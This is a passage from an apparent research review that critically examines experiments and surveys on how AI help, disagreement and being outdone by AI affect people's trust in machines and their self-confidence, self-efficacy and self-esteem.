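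People's self-confidence afterwards followed their self-confidence beforehand less closely with advice (a slope of 0.68) than without it (0.79). This means that advice raised later self-confidence by about 0.11 standard deviations for someone who began one standard deviation below average, and lowered it by the same amount for someone who began one standard deviation above. So advice brought people's self-confidence slightly closer together. Ordinary learning could explain this if the least confident had underrated themselves and the most confident had overrated themselves, but the researchers didn't test that directly.

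The advice improved people's plans. People who received it included 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people who planned alone. But they were less likely to include the steps that the researchers had secretly removed from the AI's advice (17.9%, against 24.7%), probably because they didn't check it carefully. The self-ratings on these two events are hard to interpret, because a person asked how confident she was "in planning this event" could count the help she had received or leave it out.

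The last event is a better test of what people thought they could do by themselves, since they rated their confidence just before planning it without advice. People who had received advice on earlier events were slightly less confident than before the first event, but people who had planned every event alone lost about as much confidence. Without this second group, Colombatto and colleagues might have blamed the AI for the drop, because trust in it had risen after the advised plans.

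## Experiments on disagreement with a machine and on being outdone by it

When a machine gets a question right that a person got wrong, the person can learn something about their own skill, but they may also feel inferior. In the self-esteem explanation, this feeling lowers their confidence. For the explanation to account for trust rising as confidence falls, people must also come to trust the machine more while they feel inferior to it. In most of the experiments that come close to testing this, people who felt threatened or contradicted had a lower opinion of the machine.

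### Why being outdone can hurt

In 1954, three years before he published dissonance theory, Festinger proposed that people want to know how good their abilities are, and that they compare themselves with other people when they have no objective measure. A writer, for example, has no instrument for measuring her prose, so she reads other writers. Festinger thought people prefer to compare themselves with those of similar ability, since a club chess player learns little about her own game by losing to the world champion.

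In the psychologist Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, whether such a comparison hurts depends on how well the other person did, how close they are to us, and how much the task matters to our identity. A novelist who doesn't care about cooking can enjoy her sister's cookery prize, and she enjoys it more the closer they are. If her sister wins a prize for fiction, it bothers the novelist more than a stranger's prize would, because the sisters are close.

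She can protect herself by seeing less of her sister, deciding that fiction matters less to her, or writing better novels. None of these requires her to think less of her own ability. Like most versions of dissonance theory, Tesser's model describes how people defend a good opinion of themselves, so it needs an extra assumption to predict that they will give one up.

Getting help can hurt too, because it can imply that the person couldn't manage alone. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, review research showing that people often welcome help they asked for from another person, but that unrequested help can threaten their sense of competence and independence. In a 2022 study of human helpers, Harari and two colleagues found that the threat was greater when the unrequested help came from someone of higher status, and that people then thought less of the helper.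 This seems to conflict with the finding from work teams that an expert's help needn't make people feel inferior. Perhaps people take an expert's help as guidance when they have asked for it and as criticism when they haven't.

### Does a machine count?

Festinger's reasoning implies that a writer has little reason to compare herself with a chatbot that writes a page in three seconds, because it is too unlike her. Being outdone by it also shouldn't hurt her much under Tesser's account, because it isn't close to her in the way a sister or a colleague is. So if a machine threatens people about as much as a colleague does, they must be treating it as someone to compare themselves with.

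Harari and Amir asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation for a consulting team. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Some people read that they had asked for help, and others that the helper had stepped in unprompted. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and how useful they expected the helper to be.

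| Average rating | Threat to self | Willingness to accept the help | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, on request | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 |
| ChatGPT, on request | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| Taylor, unprompted | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, unprompted | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 |

Unprompted help was about as threatening from ChatGPT as from Taylor, but help that people had asked for was more threatening from ChatGPT. Harari and Amir suggest that people find it easier to accept a colleague's favour because they expect to return it, and that nobody can return a chatbot's. They didn't measure whether people were thinking about favours. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT's help, unlike Taylor's, makes a consultant wonder whether the client needs consultants.

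A machine can therefore pose a threat, at least when people imagine the situation. But the threat was mild, as every average was below the middle of the scale.

The last column is the closest to trust, since expecting a machine to help is a large part of trusting it. People expected 0.27 points less of the helper for each extra point of threat they felt. In a divergence, people who come to doubt themselves should instead expect more of the machine. Harari and Amir treat the threat as the cause of the lower expectations, but they varied only who the helper was and who started the exchange. Someone who already disliked ChatGPT might have rated it as both useless and insulting.

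In the second experiment, 571 people imagined an AI built into PowerPoint. The threat they felt averaged 2.47 when they asked the AI for help, 2.93 when it offered help, and 2.84 when it attached a draft without asking. The last two averages did not differ significantly, so an AI that asks permission may be no less threatening than one that doesn't.

In the *Authorship Drift* writing experiment, the chatbot responded only when prompted. This is the less threatening kind of help, yet many people still lost self-efficacy. Bui and colleagues found no difference in self-efficacy between two writing assistants, but both offered help unprompted.

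Two smaller experiments support the other parts of Tesser's model. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) studied 199 software developers and found that unprompted help threatened them only when the AI was more competent than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) studied 135 people and found that unprompted help raised the threat more when the task mattered to their identity. In both experiments, people who felt threatened were less willing to accept the AI's help.

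### A programming assistant that notices you are slow

The experiment in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring a loss of self-esteem. Its 92 participants imagined taking longer than usual to write code for a new feature. In one version of the scenario, they asked a fictional assistant called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator remarked that they were slow and offered to take over.

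People then rated three statements from 1 to 7, including that CoCreator made them "feel less confident about having the skills needed to get work done". The average for this statement was 3.45 among people who had asked for help and 4.21 among those who got it unprompted. The difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and how often people programmed, but not quite significant in a simple comparison of the two averages (p is about 0.07). Satisfaction with the assistant differed more, averaging 4.23 with requested help and 3.14 with unprompted help.

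Diebel and colleagues say they measured a loss of "competence-based self-esteem", but two of their three statements are about whether people feel able to get work done, which is closer to self-efficacy. A person could agree with both and still think well of herself. To show that a loss of self-esteem lowers confidence in a task, researchers would have to measure the two separately and find that self-esteem falls first.

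Besides who spoke first, the two versions differed in how much choice people had. In both, CoCreator would share its code with the team without human review. People who asked for help had chosen not to check the code, whereas in the other version CoCreator told people they wouldn't be able to. Some of the second group may have reacted to losing control of their own project, not to the suggestion that they were slow.

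The effect of unprompted help was 0.70 points larger for each extra point people gave themselves on the AI knowledge scale. If people felt threatened because AI was mysterious to them, the effect should have been smaller in those who considered themselves knowledgeable. Perhaps those who knew more had a clearer idea of how well an AI can program. However, a sample of 92 is small for finding differences of this kind.

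People who reported a greater loss of competence were less satisfied with CoCreator (a correlation of −0.33). *The New Social Image* similarly reports that, for work in general, participants tended to feel more ownership of their work, and to find it more meaningful, when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. Neither result suggests that people come to like a machine that makes them feel diminished.

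### Losing at poker

Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness To Collaborate*, asked 797 people to imagine that they had just finished a poker tournament. The opponent was either a human or an AI, and had either beaten them or done about as well as they had. The participants then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on something unrelated to poker.

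Asbach (2024), in *Do I want to work with this AI?*, found that people preferred working with an AI to working with a human, whoever had won. But they trusted the AI less, and were less willing to work with it, if it had beaten them. Asbach attributes the lower willingness to reduced trust in the AI's benevolence and integrity, and partly to reduced trust in its competence.

The fall in trust in the AI's competence is surprising. Winning at poker is, if anything, a sign of competence, so people who were simply learning about the AI should have thought as well of it as before, or better. Their lower trust in its integrity is easier to defend, because good poker players are often good bluffers.

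*Emotionless competition at work* (2025), Graf-Vlachy's article for the Berlin research institute HIIG, explains the result by social comparison. People who lose may feel envy, self-doubt or a threat to their self-esteem, and they protect themselves by withdrawing from whoever beat them. Tesser's model describes the same defence. But the article's results are about trust and willingness to collaborate, so self-doubt is part of the explanation and not a finding.

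Poker also fits this explanation poorly, because in Tesser's model being outdone hurts most when the task matters to a person's identity, and most people don't think of themselves as poker players. If losing an imaginary tournament can lower trust, either people care about losing at almost anything or the cause is something other than a threat to identity. Asking people how much poker mattered to them would help to distinguish these explanations.

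Even so, the poker study is a problem for the self-esteem explanation of the divergence. That explanation starts with people learning that a machine is better than they are. The study's participants learned this, but their trust went down.

### Conflict, dissonance and aversion

Being contradicted by a machine is a milder experience than being outdone by one, because either side could be right, but it can still cause dissonance. A manager who trusts both her own judgement and her company's AI will expect them to agree. When they don't, she can resolve the conflict by lowering her opinion of either.

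*Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) is one of the few studies of people and AI to include dissonance in the model it tests. In an experiment with 432 employees, the researchers varied how strongly an AI's recommendation conflicted with human judgement, whether the AI was a partner or a competitor, and whether the decision was critical. More conflict led to more dissonance. Dissonance lowered people's epistemic motivation (the desire to understand the problem thoroughly) and their social motivation (roughly, concern for others' interests as well as their own), and it increased their aversion to the AI.

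Conflict affected dissonance more when employees saw the AI as a competitor and when the decision was critical. For non-critical decisions, dissonance was similar whether the AI was a partner or a competitor.

So the employees relieved their discomfort at least partly by turning against the machine, which is one of the responses dissonance theory allows. Festinger's idea that people change the belief with the least support would predict this if the employees had more reason to believe in their own judgement than in the AI. But aversion to an AI doesn't prove that self-confidence is undamaged, since a manager could avoid the AI and still worry that it was right.

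A question about how uneasy people feel would measure annoyance as well as dissonance, because being contradicted is annoying even for someone who doesn't hold two conflicting beliefs.

Ansari (2025), in *Cooperator or Competitor?*, reports two related experiments with 759 people. Dissonance was greatest when the AI was a competitor and highly capable. When the AI cooperated, speed and confidence in its predictions reduced dissonance.

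A writer who uses a chatbot to finish her essay is usually cooperating with it. According to these results, the better the chatbot is, the less dissonance she should feel, and so the less reason she has to lower her opinion of herself. That fits the finding in *Authorship Drift* that people with more trust in the chatbot lost self-efficacy more slowly. But the results count against dissonance as an explanation of the divergence, because people who use a capable and helpful machine are the most likely to grow in trust.

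### When trust and self-belief fall together

Ansari and Ghasemaghaei's main outcome was aversion to the AI. Yang (2026), in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, measured beliefs about both the machine and the person. The 859 participants in Yang's four experiments were physical education teachers, coaches, and senior students with some teaching or coaching experience. They read about a situation such as a possible sports injury, gave their own judgement, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The recommendation agreed with some participants' judgements and conflicted with others'.

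In the first experiment, trust in the AI averaged 5.42 among people it agreed with and 4.31 among people it contradicted, a large difference (d = 1.06). In the second experiment, on training plans, people who got conflicting advice scored 1.04 points lower on trust and 0.69 points lower on self-efficacy. In the third, on diagnosing errors in technique, self-efficacy was 0.61 points lower with conflicting advice. People who trusted the AI more tended to have higher self-efficacy, with correlations of 0.54 in the second experiment and 0.46 in the third.

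This is the reverse of a trust-confidence divergence, but Yang measured a different kind of self-efficacy: whether people felt able to weigh conflicting information and reach a workable decision *with the AI's support*. A coach may be as sure as ever that she can spot an injury and still expect trouble making decisions with a system that has just contradicted her. The experiments don't show whether conflict made people doubt their judgement without the AI.

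Yang also measured self-efficacy only after people had seen the advice, and every participant got advice, so being contradicted may have lowered people's self-efficacy or being agreed with may have raised it. The surviving records don't show how Yang assigned people to the groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Ordinary learning could produce the same pattern without any threat. Someone who isn't sure how good she or the machine is should lower her opinion of both when they disagree, because at least one of them has made a mistake. Suppose a coach and an app answer the same yes-or-no questions. The coach thinks her own accuracy is equally likely to be 60% or 90%, and she thinks the same of the app's, so her estimate for each is 75%. If their mistakes are independent, a single disagreement should lower both estimates to 72%, and a single agreement should raise both to about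 77%.

In Yang's fourth experiment, some people also saw the reasons for the AI's recommendation. Conflict lowered trust by 0.81 points when people saw no reasons, but when they did, the difference was 0.18 points and not significant. If people had distrusted the AI only because it hurt their pride, reasons shouldn't have helped much. But reasons could also make a threatening recommendation harder to dismiss, so people might keep trusting the AI and start to doubt themselves, which would be a step towards a divergence between the two beliefs. Yang didn't measure self-efficacy in this experiment, so it can't show whether self-efficacy fell.

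### Twenty-five predictions about students

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Wang, Ni and colleagues followed people over a series of real disagreements with an AI. They had 59 trainee teachers predict 25 students' final grades from eight facts about each student, such as earlier grades and absences. An AI trained on similar records predicted the grades too. The researchers randomly assigned 29 teachers to see the AI's prediction before deciding and 30 to decide alone first and then revise. The teachers never learned the students' real grades. After each prediction, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the AI's prediction and how confident they were in their own final decision.

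| Average rating | Trust: agreed with AI | Trust: disagreed | Confidence: agreed with AI | Confidence: disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's prediction first | 6.04 | 4.41 | 5.93 | 5.94 |
| Decided alone first | 5.89 | 4.12 | 5.68 | 5.26 |

When people disagreed with the AI, their trust in it was much lower and their own confidence was, at most, slightly lower. In the group that saw the AI's prediction first, average confidence was no lower. But Wang and colleagues found that disagreement went with lower confidence when they used a statistical model that accounts for some people being generally more confident than others.

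It's less clear what caused what, because the researchers didn't control when the AI would disagree. A teacher who saw its prediction first and then gave a different answer probably did so because she already distrusted that prediction. Her later trust rating would have largely repeated that judgment.

The random assignment gives better evidence about confidence. Teachers who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were less confident in their final decisions than teachers who saw the AI's answer first. The gap was widest among teachers who often disagreed with the AI and disappeared among those who mostly agreed with it. This fits the idea that people discover their possible mistakes only if they have committed to an answer. Some of the doubt may have been healthy, because more confident teachers tended to make larger errors.

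One part of the analysis looks like a divergence. Deciding alone first had a negative effect on confidence (−0.61) and a positive effect on trust (0.40). But the second figure compares people with the same level of confidence. Less confident people also trusted the AI less, with a coefficient of 0.68, so the overall effect on trust is about

0.40 − (0.61 × 0.68) = −0.02

or practically nothing. As the table shows, teachers who decided alone first trusted the AI slightly less on average, not more.

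After a disagreement, trust in the AI fell much further than confidence did. Self-protection could explain this, since it is more comfortable to blame the machine. Learning could explain it equally well, because a trainee teacher who has used the AI for only half an hour knows it less well than she knows herself, so a disagreement should change her view of it more. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to show people the real grades, because a teacher who was protecting herself would go on blaming the AI even after seeing that it was right.

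### When a threat could still produce the divergence

In all these experiments, people could defend their self-esteem easily and without penalty by thinking less of the machine or refusing to work with it. A threat to self-esteem can produce a divergence only if something makes that defence difficult.

Undeniable evidence of a machine's competence might lead people to trust it and doubt themselves. The poker players had no reason to think that the AI would be good at the next task, so they could doubt its competence. A radiologist who repeatedly sees a machine catch tumours that she missed can't easily decide that it is incompetent. If she prides herself on finding tumours, she may end up trusting the machine and doubting herself.

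The participants in Harari and Amir's experiments could turn down the help, but an employee whose company has built an AI into every program has to keep using it. Over several weeks she may get over the initial insult and come to depend on the machine. Her trust could then rise from a low point while her confidence stayed low. Most of these experiments couldn't have detected this because they measured people's reactions to a single imaginary encounter.

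A person who resents a machine could still trust its competence. Asbach and colleagues report results for benevolence, integrity and competence separately, and a person's opinions of the three needn't move together. A translator might hate what a machine is doing to her profession and still expect it to translate the next page well. If a researcher asked only about the machine's competence, her trust could rise as her self-esteem fell, while a question about whether she wanted to work with it would show her trust falling too.

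Another possibility follows from Tesser's model, though it isn't about machines. A writer who can't deny that the chatbot writes better, and can't avoid it, can still decide that writing was never very important to her. The comparison then stops hurting, and she can admit that the chatbot writes well and she doesn't. Her trust in the chatbot rises and her confidence in her writing falls, but her self-esteem holds steady because it no longer depends on writing. Researchers who measured only her self-esteem would find no change and might wrongly conclude that it played no part in her loss of confidence. To detect this, they would need to ask her repeatedly how much writing matters to her, and check whether it began to matter less before she started rating the chatbot higher and herself lower.

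### What the experiments measured instead of self-esteem

The experiments in this area mostly measure something narrower than self-esteem. Harari and Amir, Adam and colleagues, and Goutier and colleagues measured how threatened people felt by a helper. Diebel and colleagues measured a loss in how competent people felt, Yang measured people's self-efficacy with an AI's support, and Wang and colleagues measured people's confidence in decisions they had made with an AI.

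*Feedback from AI Team Members* (2026) measured a different part of self-image. Its 511 participants imagined getting feedback from a human or AI teammate on how trustworthy they were. Those who got inaccurate feedback rated themselves as less trustworthy than those who got accurate feedback. Participants' trust in the teammate did not depend on whether it was a human or an AI. This is some evidence that a teammate's feedback can change how people see themselves, even when it is wrong. But people can see themselves as less trustworthy without losing confidence in their skill, and losing that confidence need not lower their self-esteem.

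People can also feel threatened without losing self-esteem. In Tesser's model and in Steele's, people respond to a threat by trying to repair their opinion of themselves. A high threat rating shows that they felt a need to defend themselves, but it doesn't show whether the defence worked. Someone who felt insulted by CoCreator, decided that it was a bad product and went back to her code might finish the day with her self-esteem intact. To test whether self-esteem fell, researchers would have to measure general self-esteem before people encountered the machine and again some time afterwards, alongside their confidence in doing the task alone.

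## Surveys and classroom studies

In most experiments, people used a machine for an hour or less, which is too short to tell whether self-doubt lasts. An employee who uses a chatbot every day for a year might lose more confidence than someone who writes one essay with it, or she might get used to it and recover. Researchers have followed people for weeks or months at work and in writing courses, but they have usually measured either trust or self-confidence, not both. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether trust rises or self-confidence falls than about whether the two happen together.

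### Confidence and critical thinking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI, in their ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks, for example by checking a source or revising a prompt.

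The table shows how the odds of reporting critical thinking changed when one rating was a point higher and everything else in the researchers' statistical model stayed the same.

| Rating one point higher | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | 0.31 | 1.36 |

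Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task. Under the model, that chance would fall to 43% if she were one point more confident in the AI, or rise to 66% if she were one point more confident in herself.

People's general trust in AI made no detectable difference (a coefficient of −0.01). Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence in the AI on a particular task already accounted for anything general trust would have explained.

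The survey found that confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself are related to critical thinking in opposite directions. This doesn't show that people who trust the AI more have less confidence in themselves. A programmer, for example, could be confident in both her own code and the AI's. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's confidence had changed.

Some participants said they accepted the AI's version because they doubted that they could check grammar or write a legal letter themselves. In these cases, self-doubt seems to have led to reliance, rather than the other way round. Another participant studied the AI's corrections to an important email and found that his later emails needed fewer. This gave him reason to become more confident in himself as well as in the AI. However, only 13 of the 319 participants mentioned wanting to improve their skills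 as a reason for thinking critically.

### A year of depending on AI

In *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI*, Wen, Lei and Liu (2025) followed 1,108 employees recruited through six companies. In June 2024, the employees rated their dependence on AI using statements adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, such as "I rely too much on AI". In December, they rated their self-efficacy at work. Employees who had been one standard deviation more dependent in June had self-efficacy about 0.38 standard deviations lower in December. The researchers adjusted for other differences, including age, type of job and how much people used AI.

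Wen and colleagues explain this much as Bandura might, arguing that employees have fewer successes of their own when AI takes over critical tasks. They add that employees may feel inferior when they compare their skills with the AI's.

However, they measured self-efficacy only in December, so they can't show that it fell. Suppose dependence and self-efficacy already had a correlation of −0.54 in June, and self-efficacy in June had a correlation of 0.7 with self-efficacy in December. Even if dependence had no effect on self-efficacy after June, we would expect dependence in June to have a correlation of about −0.38 (−0.54 × 0.7) with self-efficacy in December.

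The dependence scale makes this explanation plausible, because someone who says that she relies too much on AI and feels anxious without it is already expressing some doubt about coping alone. About 62% of these employees used AI for half an hour a day or less, which left plenty of time for successes of their own. The self-efficacy questions covered solving problems and meeting goals at work in general, so an employee could also count what she achieved with AI.

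Wen and colleagues didn't measure trust, whereas *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) measured trust but not people's confidence in their own skill. Employees of a state transportation department answered 16 questions before they started using the AI assistant Copilot, and again in their eighth week. Four questions were about trust, and the others were about Copilot's usefulness, its ease of use and whether people intended to use it. Asking the questions from both studies each time would have been a reasonable test of whether trust and self-confidence diverge.

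An experiment with professionals gives better evidence that some kinds of AI use lower self-efficacy. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 paper by E. H. Lee and colleagues, who ran a preregistered experiment with 269 people and a follow-up survey of 270. They defined self-efficacy as confidence in completing work without AI. According to Penn State, where one of the researchers works, participants did writing tasks like those in their jobs, with and without AI. Copying the AI's responses could make people doubt their skills, while using AI to develop their own ideas reduced the harm. This fits self-efficacy theory's prediction that people lose the most confidence where a machine replaces their own work. But the abstract describes effects on self-efficacy, ownership and meaning, not on trust.

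Futurism's *Battle of Wits* describes a similar pattern in a study by Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral student at Middlesex University. People who relied heavily on AI seemed less confident in their own reasoning, while those who edited, questioned or rejected its output were more confident. We can't infer from this pattern alone that editing builds confidence, because confident people may be more willing to overrule a machine.

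Some researchers ask people directly whether AI has made them less capable. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* includes an "erosion of self-efficacy" scale, on which people rate whether their ability to think independently has declined as they got used to AI. A separate rating measures how confident they feel now about working independently. Like the students in the Pac-Man experiment, people answering the erosion questions have to remember how capable they used to feel. People who have read several articles about AI making people stupid may also report a decline without having noticed one in themselves.

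### Learning to write with AI

Researchers have found that self-efficacy tends to rise in writing courses. *Self-Efficacy and Strategy in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* followed 32 Chinese doctoral students through a 16-week course in academic English writing with AI support. Their writing self-efficacy rose gradually, especially for grammar and organisation, while their self-efficacy for using AI rose early and then levelled off. Their self-efficacy for higher-order revisions, the larger changes that go beyond correcting sentences, remained low. The abstract mentions neither a comparison group nor a measure of trust.

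There is no sign of a general loss of confidence, but students' self-efficacy for larger revisions stayed low. Self-efficacy theory would predict this if students were leaving those revisions to the AI, but it could also happen if larger revisions are hard to learn in 16 weeks. Records of whether the student or the AI made each revision would help to separate these explanations.

In *Beyond grammar*, Huang and Chen (2026) studied 53 undergraduates in East China who were learning Chinese as a second language. For eight weeks, one group got feedback from ChatGPT while writing, and a comparison group relied on traditional support from a teacher. At the end, the ChatGPT group wrote better and had gained more self-efficacy, particularly for coming up with ideas, following conventions and managing their own work.

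In interviews, students said they liked the immediate, low-pressure feedback and that it helped them correct their work and develop ideas. Bandura's theory can explain the gain in confidence through both successful practice and reduced anxiety. Ordinary learning can explain it too, since students whose writing improved had good reason to become more confident. Some worried about relying on ChatGPT too much, but a person can have that worry and still feel more capable than before.

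Huang and Chen report no measure of trust in their abstract. If students also came to trust ChatGPT more, then trust and self-efficacy rose together rather than diverging. That wouldn't contradict the falls in self-efficacy in single writing sessions, because a student can feel discouraged when ChatGPT corrects her paragraph and still write better paragraphs by the end of term.

### Trust and self-efficacy with AI

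Alqurni (2026), in *Exploring the role of agentic AI in fostering self-efficacy, autonomy support*, surveyed people at Saudi universities about AI that can act with some independence, such as a tutor that suggests what to study next. People who trusted AI more tended to have higher self-efficacy (a correlation of 0.386), which the survey measured as confidence in reaching academic goals *with AI support*. The correlation is therefore not clear evidence against a divergence between trust in AI and people's confidence in their own work.

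Trust also didn't predict this self-efficacy once Alqurni accounted for other opinions about AI. The coefficient for trust was −0.053, not significantly different from zero. The raw correlation can be divided up using the published figures:

0.386 = −0.053 + (0.570 × 0.532) + (0.137 × 0.516) + (0.097 × 0.672)

The first term is the direct link between trust and self-efficacy. The brackets are for ease of use, usefulness, and the feeling that AI lets people make their own decisions about learning. In each bracket, the first number is how strongly that opinion predicted self-efficacy, and the second is its correlation with trust. Ease of use contributes 0.303, more than three-quarters of the total. People who found AI easy to use tended both to trust it and to feel capable with it.

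Alqurni also describes the survey's sample inconsistently, as 280, 260 or 256 students and elsewhere as teaching staff with an average of seven years' experience. One table gives a correlation of 0.97 between self-efficacy and people's ratings of their own learning behaviour, so the two sets of questions may have measured nearly the same thing.

### Self-esteem before trust

*Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people's view of themselves may influence how much they trust a machine. The researchers measured the self-esteem, general self-efficacy and current anxiety of 47 people before introducing them to an automated driving system. The participants then spent about five minutes in a driving simulator, where the system overtook other cars and handed back control at roadworks. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the system.

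People with higher self-esteem trusted the system more (a correlation of 0.37), as did people with higher self-efficacy (0.29). Those who felt more anxious beforehand trusted it less (−0.40). The analysis fits the idea that people with a low opinion of themselves feel more anxious about an unfamiliar machine, and so trust it less.

This is the opposite of what we'd expect if self-doubt led people to trust machines. However, the study compared different people and didn't track changes within anyone, so it can't show whether a person's trust falls when her self-esteem does. Participants reported their self-esteem before the drive, so the drive couldn't have affected those answers, but something else, such as a generally cheerful outlook, may have raised both self-esteem and trust. The study also had only 47 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between self-esteem and trust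 is wide, from about 0.09 to 0.59.

General self-esteem is different from confidence at a task. A driver with high self-esteem may feel relaxed about trying an automated driving system, but one who is confident in her driving may see less reason to let it take over. Lee and Moray found that operators relied on automation less when they were confident in their manual control, which could be true even if high self-esteem makes people more willing to try automation.

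### Could a brief loss of confidence do harm?

A fall in self-confidence would matter more if it led to depression or anxiety. Sowislo and Orth (2013), in *Does low self-esteem predict depression and anxiety?*, combined 77 studies of self-esteem and depression and 18 of self-esteem and anxiety, all of which followed people over time. To account for people who were already depressed, they used the formula:

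β = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between earlier self-esteem and later depression, r₂ between earlier and later depression, and r₁₂ between self-esteem and depression at the start. Suppose these are −0.44, 0.60 and −0.55. Then β is (−0.44 + 0.33) / (1 − 0.30), or about −0.16. Most of the original correlation disappears because people with low self-esteem were often already depressed. Wen and colleagues couldn't make this kind of adjustment for self-efficacy because they had no earlier measurement of it.

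These correlations are invented, but Sowislo and Orth did find an average effect of −0.16 for self-esteem on later depression. The effect of depression on later self-esteem was half as large, at −0.08. For anxiety, the effects were similar in both directions, at −0.10 from self-esteem to anxiety and −0.08 from anxiety to self-esteem. Sowislo and Orth leave open whether low self-esteem causes depression, since a factor they didn't adjust for could contribute to both.

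Even if it does, this wouldn't show that a writer is at risk because she feels less capable after an hour with a chatbot. The studies measured global self-esteem, whereas she has lost confidence in one skill. They also compared people with higher and lower self-esteem, with a median of nine months between measurements. *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Self-Esteem, Life Satisfaction, and Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms* distinguishes trait self-esteem, a fairly stable sense of worth, from state self-esteem, which changes with mood and circumstances. If the chatbot affects her self-esteem at all, it may affect only her state self-esteem, and the effect may pass within hours.

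*What constitutes vulnerable self-esteem?* (Sowislo, Orth and Meier, 2014) tested whether such swings in self-esteem predict depression. It followed 372 adults for six months and 235 young adults for six weeks, with daily diaries during part of each study. In both studies, people with low self-esteem had more depressive symptoms later, but people whose self-esteem rose and fell more in response to events did not. General instability in self-esteem predicted later symptoms only in the second study, and more weakly than low self-esteem did.

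A temporary drop in self-esteem after being outdone by a chatbot is probably not much of a risk in itself, but repeated drops could matter if they gradually lowered a person's usual self-esteem. To show that AI use has this effect, researchers would need to find that users' self-esteem stayed lower for weeks or months and fell more than that of similar people who didn't use AI.

### What surveys and courses can establish

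| Study | Duration | Comparison group | Trust in AI | Belief about oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One survey | None | Measured once | Ability without AI |
| Wen and colleagues | One year | None | Not measured | Ability at work, measured once |
| *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* | Eight weeks | None | Measured twice | Not measured |
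| *Self-Efficacy and Strategy in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* | 16 weeks | None mentioned | None mentioned | Writing, revising and using AI |
| Huang and Chen | Eight weeks | Teacher support | None mentioned | Writing |
| Alqurni | One survey | None | Measured once | Reaching goals with AI |

The surveys can show which beliefs tend to occur together, but not which came first. If Wen and colleagues had measured trust and unaided self-confidence in both June and December, they could at least have checked whether people who trusted AI more in June had lost more confidence by December.

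Courses are better for seeing how beliefs change, but they combine AI use with teaching and practice. Suppose 16 weeks of lessons and practice raise students' self-efficacy by 1.5 points, while relying on AI lowers it by 0.5. Their self-efficacy would still rise by one point, and AI would appear to have helped. To detect the loss, researchers would need a comparison group with the same lessons and practice but no AI.

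Huang and Chen's comparison group partly solves this problem, but their study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. It also compared ChatGPT with a teacher's support, so any advantage for ChatGPT could arise because it builds confidence or because students had to wait for the teacher. Researchers could instead randomly assign students in a course to feedback from ChatGPT or a teacher, ask about their trust throughout, and have them write a final essay alone. This would reveal more about the divergence than a much larger survey.
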